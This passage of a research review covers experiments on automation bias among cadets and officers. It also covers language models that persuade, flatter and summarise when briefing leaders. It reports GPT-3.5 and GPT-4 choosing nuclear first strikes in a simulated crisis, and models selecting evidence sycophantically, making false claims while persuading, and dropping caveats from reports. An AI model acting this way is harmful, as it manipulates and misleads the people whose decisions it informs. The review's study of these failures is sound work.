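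### Judge, take advice, judge again

Experimenters get round this problem in three steps. A participant first makes a judgement alone. The experimenter then supplies advice, which is right in some rounds and wrong in others, and the participant can keep the first answer or change it. In some rounds the advice comes from a human analyst, which shows whether people treat a machine differently. For a participant who disagrees with the machine at first, there are four possible results:

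| | Participant changes to match the machine | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Machine is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Both rows matter because a person can avoid automation bias by ignoring every suggestion, or avoid algorithm aversion by obeying every suggestion, without using any judgement. A well-calibrated person accepts right corrections much more often than wrong ones.

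Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this design with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer. The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

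### A little knowledge of AI

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. After advice from the algorithm, people with the lowest scores had a predicted 20% chance of changing their answer. That chance rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for people with the highest scores.

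They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and people who know it well use it more selectively.

The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than this suggests. It includes every change of answer after AI advice, even changes from wrong to right. The experiment did not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so something else about the well-informed participants could explain their reluctance. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample also had very few experts.

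Horowitz and Kahn also report a result that bears more directly on calibration. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased.

Confidence also mattered. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested made people more likely to follow it, but mainly those who already trusted AI more than the median participant. A defence ministry that publishes good test results may therefore persuade mainly the officers who already trust AI.

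### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. Their main result uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in some of the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice.

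The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow right advice in about 45%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. They changed 8.5% of their answers for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Neither description had a significant effect on the matched civilians. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher overall rates of changed answers for both groups, so the ratios are safer to use than the levels.)

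In this experiment, advice was right or wrong at random, whichever description came with it. The cadets could not discover this because only the practice rounds gave feedback. A good staff officer should respond to evidence of testing, but a supplier who labelled a poor system "extensively tested" would have gained the same extra trust.

### What the percentages count

The 3.9% understates how often cadets follow wrong AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which should give about 524 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so the 3.9% is a share of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right and automation bias was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the cadets still did better, with a rate of 8.3% against 18.2%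 for civilians.

A bigger problem with the 45% is that it must include many rounds in which the cadets' first answer was already right. About half of their 516 rounds, or 258, would have come with right advice, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right as often as during practice (77%), about 199 of the 258 already matched the advice, and the cadets rejected a right correction in only 30 of the other 59. The same calculation for the civilians, who scored 52% during practice, gives 304 rejected corrections out of 382.

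These estimates are rough, because the real rounds were harder than the practice ones, but they show that two nearly identical figures could hide a large difference in the cadets' favour. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the machine from confidence in their own answers. Real accidents are just as hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, although the official inquiry described the crew as misreporting what its screens showed, not knowingly overruling them.

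### Three years and an aircraft

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI may explain it. Their statistics give little support to the role of AI teaching, because after they controlled for which group a person belonged to, neither background in AI nor attitude to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, so the cadets' greater skill at spotting aircraft is not an obvious explanation.

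The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so few civilians can have had much experience of a chatbot that makes fluent mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter, because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason addresses people's ability to do the task but not their trust in a machine. The second fits poorly with their remark that the cadets' higher AI scores partly reflect greater exposure since 2022. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, three more years of exposure could have made the civilians either more or less likely to follow a machine.

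The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. The adjusted figures account for sex but not country. Surveying American students of the same age in the same month as the cadets would have given a much cleaner comparison.

The task also limits what the result means for strategic decisions. In the easier rounds, the screen showed the evidence participants needed to check the machine. A leader reading an assessment of an enemy's intentions has nothing similar to check it against, and is closer to a participant in the harder rounds that Kahn and colleagues had to leave out.

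The machine was also unusually bad. It chose correctly between two possible answers about half the time, which is no better than chance. People tend to check reliable systems less, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets might therefore do worse after a year with a good system than they did after ten rounds with a poor one.

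### When the stakes rise

Two experiments with deadlier choices seem to contradict each other. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close copy of an AI system that recommends military targets. Its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

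*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment by Shereshevsky and two other researchers. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that soldiers will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny.

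An undergraduate thesis found the opposite in simulated nuclear crises. Its 113 participants were in a position like Stanislav Petrov's during the false missile warning of 1983. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each one, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that the experimenter had written but attributed to an AI trained on military data.

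After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI's assessments were reliable in all four. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. In that group, 31.4% launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8% of people who had no AI. These percentages correspond to about 11 of 35 people and 3 of 34, so the effect is large but based on few decisions.

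The AI's assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it was not independent confirmation. A participant who had understood the indicators had little reason to change their estimate much. Four correct assessments in a row give some reason to trust a forecaster, but not much reason when a mistake means nuclear war.

The participants' low threshold for action was as worrying as their trust in the AI. They tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. At 61%, a strike is worthwhile only if a mistaken one would do less than about 1.6 times the harm a justified one would prevent (0.61/0.39 ≈ 1.6). Better judgement about the AI would not have made these participants safe, because an accurate warning of a 67% chance of attack would also have led them to strike.

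The nuclear and Israeli results can both be right, because the experiments made different comparisons. The Israeli experiment compared advice from a machine with advice from human officers, while the nuclear experiment compared advice from a machine with no advice. People may follow any adviser too readily, and human advisers even more readily than machines. The nuclear experiment could not test this, because no participant received the same warning from a person. Participants in the Israeli experiment approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them, but this was a mistake only if the machine was as accurate as the officers, so it does not necessarily show aversion in the sense of rejecting correct advice.

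The Israeli participants were military personnel, while 68% of those in the nuclear experiment said they had no significant relevant expertise.

The thesis tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same crises, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After four reliable AI assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the AI's warning. Newer models may behave differently, but a staff that uses one model to check another should test whether the checking model simply agrees with the one it checks.

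### Hesitation and stated trust

Participants in experiments on security professionals and senior officers more closely resemble the people who brief leaders, but these experiments do not measure errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) tested how national security decision-makers from across the US responded to AI in a simulated crisis. They became wary and less assertive when they saw AI shaping the main events, but not when AI was absent or gave only limited help to human analysts. The effect depended partly on how much training they had. But the caution disappeared among people who thought AI could fully replace them, and education did little to make their decisions more prudent.

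The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, describes a simulation of this kind in which the threat was interference by a foreign government. Its nearly 700 participants worked in emergency management or homeland security in the US, Britain, Germany or Slovenia. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a set of crisis games from 2023 that also treated AI as something the other side has. The games varied what experienced players knew about a rival power's AI, but did not give them AI advice.

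Whyte has also studied crises in which the AI is on the participants' own side. In two large simulations, military and policy professionals faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as an adviser, or with AI that had authority to make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it only advised them, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

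Hesitation is useful if there is time to gather more information, but dangerous if missiles will land in fifteen minutes. These comparisons varied the AI's role but not whether it was right, so they cannot show whether hesitant participants avoided mistakes. The adviser role, which is how armed forces mostly plan to use AI, did not make people noticeably more careful.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers, from whose ranks the United States will draw future generals and admirals, are among the most senior participants in any of these experiments. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko varied nine features at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and regulation, to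 estimate the effect of each one separately.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and the highest number of deaths lowered trust to 0.47. Officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, though their trust was almost as high under American regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology did not affect their trust.

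Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism, but most of these averages are above 0.5, the neutral point on his scale. The officers were also fairly consistent. When he showed them the same description before and after the nine tasks, their answers agreed 87% of the time. Pairs of answers from the models in the nuclear benchmark agreed at most 71% of the time, although the questions were different and the officers may have remembered the answers they had given minutes earlier.

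The article's title refers to the war room, but the officers read about technology that Army forces use in the field, on ground, air or space platforms. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute and apparently an earlier account of the same survey, Lushenko describes the survey as being about partnering with machines "on the battlefield". He argues that senior officers probably judge AI in similar ways at every level of war, since their job is to connect tactics with strategy. That is possible, but an assessment of Beijing's intentions does not come with a precision rating or a number of civilian deaths, so an officer would have to decide whether to believe it without the information that mattered most in the survey.

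Stated trust may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes realistic simulations in which researchers watched people decide whether to use lethal force. The findings suggest that people sometimes do not consider an AI tool's output at all. An observer could easily mistake someone who never looked at the advice for someone who considered and rejected it.

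No head of government took part in any of these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a self-confident leader would change their mind less often after machine advice. But the participants in that study gained their confidence from practice rounds with immediate feedback, which no leader gets for decisions about war.

### Training and screens

The largest improvement in these experiments came from letting people see the machine fail. In the nuclear experiment, the AI gave a third group an absurdly high risk assessment in one of the first four crises. In the fifth crisis, only 9.1% of this group (about 4 of 44 people) launched, almost the same share as among people without AI.

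That is good evidence that a staged failure can reduce automation bias, at least for a few minutes. It does not show that the group became better at judging when to trust the AI, because they may simply have stopped listening to it. The experiment contained no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were easy to misread, so a course that taught officers to ignore every alarm would have scored just as well. Armed forces that adopt this kind of training should test officers afterwards on both true and false warnings.

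In the Israeli experiments, by contrast, more detailed information removed the gap between people's willingness to act on advice from the AI and from human officers. According to the abstract, it also led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But treating the two alike is an improvement only if the AI's advice is as reliable as an officer's. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users check the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

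This matters for language models because they can write a persuasive explanation of a false statement. An officer can check a statement by following a link to the informant's original report, while a paragraph about why the model rated the report credible mostly adds claims the officer has to take on trust.

The evidence for general education about AI is mixed. The cadets did better than the civilians, but their knowledge of AI did not explain the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could make complete beginners rely on AI more than they should, though the rise in reliance is only about five percentage points and knowledge may not be the cause. Judging by Whyte's results, training may also do little for people who already think AI can replace them.

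Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that keeping a human in the loop does not by itself prevent over-reliance on a machine. She thinks armed forces could handle the problem better than companies, because they control how they test systems and train users. As an example of justified reliance, she cites the US Navy's instruction that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer flies that part better than they do. Engineers can check that claim over many launches, but there is no comparable record for checking strategic advice.

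### When the machine gives no warning

People can also go wrong by doing nothing because a machine raised no alert. Researchers call this an error of omission, and following wrong advice an error of commission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omissions, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. The nuclear experiment tested a false alarm but not a missed attack.

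Omissions could be especially important in AI summaries. If a summary leaves out the informant's message that the missile launchers were really fuel lorries, the reader has no wrong advice to reject and no sign that anything is missing. An experimenter could test this by giving officers the original reports with a summary that omits an important one, and recording how many officers found it.

Such an exercise would still be easier than a real crisis. Officers who know they are in an experiment may search the files because they expect a trick, while an officer with three minutes to brief a president may not open them.

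## Experiments on persuasion and summarising: how a model could change what a leader believes

If an officer reads only a model's summary and never opens the original files, the model can change the officer's picture of a crisis, and then the leader's, without stating anything false. It can omit some reports, put one at the top, drop a source's "perhaps", list one option first, or agree with whatever the user already believes. Researchers have tested most of these effects, though usually on members of the public judging cameras, health claims or number puzzles.

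### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment on how far models can change people's opinions when instructed to persuade them. In the experiment, 76,977 adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A follow-up to an earlier round with GPT-4o found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

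Leaders read briefings more often than they argue with chatbots, so the results for written messages may be more relevant. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. That implies an effect of about 7 points for the message alone.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the instruction to use facts reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

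The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Checking a model's facts would therefore protect accuracy but might not reduce the model's influence.

A supplier or an official with access to the instructions of a defence ministry's briefing system could tell it to persuade the president, which the ministry itself would not knowingly do. This does not require a leading model. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9.

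### Drafting with a biased assistant

Staff officers are more likely to draft with a model than to debate with one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The posts written with this assistant moved towards that side, and so did the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

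That assistant used GPT-3, but *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same effect in two later experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

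*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort deciding whether to accept suggestions and less on coming up with ideas. They did not notice the influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. An officer who approves a model's draft after changing a few words could likewise believe the assessment was their own.

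### Agreement as a way of selecting evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or implies, even when that makes its answer less truthful. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat it as a problem of how the model selects evidence, rather than as flattery, which is how people often think of it. Suppose an analyst tells a model that the enemy is preparing to attack and asks for relevant reports. If the model chooses reports that fit this theory, each one looks like new support, even though the model would have found something to fit almost any theory.

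Their proof does not require the analyst to be biased. Let h be a theory, d₀ the evidence an analyst starts with and d₁ the evidence the model supplies. Each analyst picks a theory according to how probable d₀ makes it, and the model then draws d₁ from what that theory predicts. Averaged over all the theories and examples that could come up,

E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

The right-hand side is what the analysts believed before they consulted the model, so the group has learned nothing. But each analyst grows more certain of their own first guess as the examples accumulate.

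Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another valid sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. If someone guessed "numbers rising by two", the sequence 8-10-12 would fit that guess, while 2-8-14 would show that it was wrong.

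| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Told to confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Told to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm every guess, even though the default chatbot's examples were valid. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise people but not how to choose examples, 11.8% found the rule. Removing compliments from a military chatbot would therefore not solve the problem.

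The puzzle was abstract and nothing depended on it. More people in the random group also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which could distort the confidence figures. But a military equivalent is easy to imagine, such as a list of six authentic reports that all happen to support the commander's theory.

Batista and Griffiths also collect measurements of sycophancy in 2025. In one set of medical and mathematical questions, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, and in 14.7% they abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. In another study, models from seven families agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but the number puzzle experiment used a fairly recent one.

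Users are unlikely to complain about a sycophantic model, because they tend to prefer it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. After brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme and more certain views, and rated those chatbots' answers as better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also found that people prefer models that validate them. A ministry that buys whichever system its officers like best could end up with the most sycophantic one.

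### What comes first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading an AI summary before or after customer reviews affects how people rate a product. The researchers showed 278 Americans the seller's description of a product, followed by an AI summary and four reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had rewritten real AI summaries from Amazon so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

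A summary moved attitudes by an estimated 0.9 points if it came before the reviews and 0.4 points if it came after them. Reviews had similar influence in either position. Most of the difference came from negative summaries, which moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when shown first, compared with only 0.3 for positive ones. The seller's description had probably already made people favourable, which left little room for praise to sway them. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, and they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

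*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages about disputed health topics. A summary that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a page with no summary. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly increased the effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

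The designs may explain the difference. Wang's participants had to commit to a rating before they saw the second source, while Xu's could see the whole page at once. A president who forms a view from the summary at breakfast and gets the underlying reports at noon is more like Wang's participants.

Evidence on whether the option a model lists first influences a leader's choice is more indirect, because neither experiment used a list of options. The effect may be small, since a reader can compare everything on a short list at once, as on a search page. Planners could test this by giving officers the same options in different orders and comparing their choices.

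Summaries can also change the tone of their source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that models that are now old changed the tone between positive, neutral and negative in 21.86% of summaries. A later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary instead of the original review. That figure is not typical of everyday use, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone and tested only 70 people (UC San Diego Today, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*).

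A summary can also mislead by sounding fair. In an experiment with 144 people, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found that AI summaries made polarised online discussions look more balanced than they were. If five agencies doubt that an attack is coming and one expects it, a summary with a paragraph for each view could make a leader think the agencies are evenly split.

### Doubts that disappear

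*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on lost caveats. The researchers gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from the findings of chest X-ray reports. The models had to paraphrase each sentence, or rewrite it as science news or in plain language for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical single rater's did.

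The models changed the level of certainty in 12.5% to 75.3% of rewrites, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. The problem persisted in larger models, with Claude Opus 4.7 changing the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences it turned into news and GPT-5.4 changing 46.1%.

The X-ray reports are a better comparison for intelligence work than science news, because journalists often write that way on purpose. Like an intelligence report, each X-ray report describes one case that the model has no other information about, in a profession with its own conventions for expressing doubt. Models changed certainty less often in these reports, in 12.5% to 38.3% of single sentences and 2% to 5% of the sentences in whole reports, though Belem and colleagues had not validated their method as thoroughly for whole documents.

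Even a low error rate can build up when one model's output becomes the next one's input, as might happen between translation, filing and briefing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that became less certain hardly changed.

Telling models to preserve certainty, along with two similar instructions, reduced the share of paraphrases that altered certainty in the scientific task only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average looked right although many individual sentences were still wrong. An accurate average does not help a commander who acts on one report at a time.

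Summaries can also broaden a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for changes such as turning "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients". For medical articles, the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more likely. The models differed widely, and summaries by three versions of Claude were not significantly broader than the originals.

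Lowering the temperature setting, an easy remedy to try, greatly reduced overgeneralising in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but increased changes of certainty in Belem's. The two studies measured different faults in different models, so a staff would have to test its own system for both.

For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news using the open web. The EBU reports at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, which gives them some reason to be strict. The project built on an earlier BBC test, and the EBU reports that the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant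 problem has since fallen from 51% to 37%.

A military system that searches selected files might do better than a public chatbot searching the web. But missing or wrong references, the most common of these faults, would particularly harm an intelligence staff, because officers need the references to check everything else.

### What "possible" means

Intelligence agencies express uncertainty with a small set of words that people understand differently. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the typical percentages people attach to these words, including 20% for "unlikely", 70% for "likely" and 75% for "we believe". Answers commonly varied by 10 or 15 percentage points either way.

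Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give percentages for 11 words for probability, such as "unlikely", and compared the answers with those from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and most of their averages were close to people's. The exception was "possible", which people put at about 37% on average and models at about 51%. Most models also gave "unlikely" a somewhat higher probability than people did.

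That test presented the words without context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models interpreted the same word as a higher probability when it described something they already treated as true. People do this too, but much less. If a model's training data portrays a country as aggressive, the model could interpret "likely" as a higher probability in a report about that country than in one about its neighbour.

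### Three sentences and their summary

An invented report shows how these faults combine:

> An informant who heard it from a friend in the brigade says that the crews have received live warheads. Satellite pictures show eight launchers leaving the garrison, as they did before last autumn's exercise. We judge that an attack is unlikely, but our confidence is low because we have only one human source.

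A model then summarises it:

> Eight launchers have left the garrison and their crews have received live warheads. Human and satellite reporting indicates a possible attack.

The summary presents hearsay as fact, omits the exercise, and changes "unlikely" to "possible", although it reads better than the report and almost everything in it comes from there. A reader who gives "unlikely" and "possible" their usual numerical values would raise their probability estimate from about 20% to 37%. If another model processes the summary, the estimate may be nearer 51%.

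The lost details matter even more to a leader who weighs the evidence personally. Suppose the leader initially puts the chance of attack at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The launchers leave every autumn, so their departure is about equally likely with or without an attack and doesn't change the odds. Second-hand talk of warheads might be twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. That would raise the odds to 2 to 9, a chance of about 18%, which fits the analysts' "unlikely".

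The summary gives no innocent reason for the departure, so the leader might reasonably consider it three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. Live warheads, now stated as a fact, might be ten times as likely. The odds of an attack become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%, although the leader has reasoned equally well in both cases.

"Human and satellite reporting" also sounds like independent confirmation, though the satellite detected only the launchers and the informant mentioned only the warheads. The summary omits the low confidence too. US intelligence assessments state confidence separately from likelihood, according to guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021). A leader who sees only the summary doesn't know that the 20% rests on one human source, which would be a reason to wait for another intercept.

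### Would it work on a leader in a crisis?

Leaders are harder to persuade than people taking an online survey. They have advisers who argue back, agencies that compete to correct one another, and opinions about foreign rivals that they may have defended for years. Participants in the persuasion experiment heard only the model's side. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political conversations with an AI outside a study.

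Knowledge and firm opinions offer limited protection against persuasion. Xu and colleagues found that people who knew less about a topic were more easily swayed by summaries of benefits, but familiarity did not clearly protect people's attitudes from summaries of harms. In the British experiment, people who initially disagreed with the model changed their views more than average, partly because their views started further from the model's. With a sycophantic model, a strong opinion contributes to the problem because the model searches for evidence that supports it.

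A crisis also makes some of the faults worse. Nobody has time to read the original reports, and models may give less help with uncertainty just when a leader most needs it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

On this evidence, a model is unlikely to talk a well-advised leader out of a settled view of an enemy. It could more easily strengthen a suspicion the leader already has, or leave out of a summary the caveat that would have made an adviser ask a question. No experiment described here measured either effect on someone with the power to start a war.

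### Several staffs, one model

Comparing reports from rival agencies protects a leader only if the agencies make different mistakes. Suppose a model drops the doubt from one report in five, about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 made X-ray sentences more certain. If three agencies used unrelated systems with that error rate, all three would lose the same doubt in fewer than 1% of cases (0.2³ = 0.008), so a leader who compared their papers would nearly always find the doubt in at least one. If all three used the same model and its errors coincided completely, they would all lose the doubt in 20% of cases.

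The true figure would lie somewhere in between, because models vary from one run to the next. But using different suppliers would not make the errors fully independent, because most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested, from several companies, erred towards too much certainty.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines whether nine models slant social media posts in one direction when they draft or polish them from text that people have written. A slant too slight to notice in one post can add up if everyone's posts go through the same model. The same could happen to the drafts that agencies send one another.

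Sycophancy could instead divide staffs. *When the market asks no price* reports a benchmark in which models supported both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A hawkish adviser and a cautious one could consult the same system about the same crisis, and each come to the meeting with what looked like outside support for their view.

### Where a model can improve a leader's beliefs

The same abilities can correct mistaken beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a belief in their own words, a model restated it in one sentence that they would accept, and the researchers measured the effect by how strongly participants believed that sentence. A model that has the facts right might similarly help a leader who has misread an enemy.

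A model can also supply evidence that a user would not think to ask for, as the random examples did in the number puzzle. A staff could ask for a random sample of the day's reports alongside those the model selects as relevant, or for the three reports that least fit the staff's current theory. In the George Mason exercise, GPT-4 raised options that the human players had missed, which suggests that models can contribute more than criticism.

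In the shopping experiment, Wang and colleagues found that reviews could displace a first impression but an AI summary could not. Showing officers one or two original reports before the summary might therefore limit the summary's influence, and would take perhaps a minute. Nobody knows whether the result holds for intelligence.

Designers can also stop a model from seeing evidence without its caveats. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a system for reports on malicious software that gives the model only selected pieces of evidence, never the raw data. Each piece has a label showing how well other evidence supports it, and the model must include these labels in its summary. A human analyst then approves, edits or rejects the result. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) takes a similar approach to messages posted during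 emergencies, giving each one scores for plausibility and confidence that the final report can use.

Such labels are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, and models do not yet judge confidence well in this field. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) argues that tests on short reports make models look more capable than they are, and warns against automated systems that rely on a model's stated confidence. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) sets out a full standard for verified intelligence. Every claim must be traceable to a source, confidence must match accuracy, disagreements between sources must be visible, and an analyst must check the result. None of the papers it reviewed showed a model meeting all these requirements.

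## Security tests: corrupted data, hidden instructions and attacks on surrounding systems

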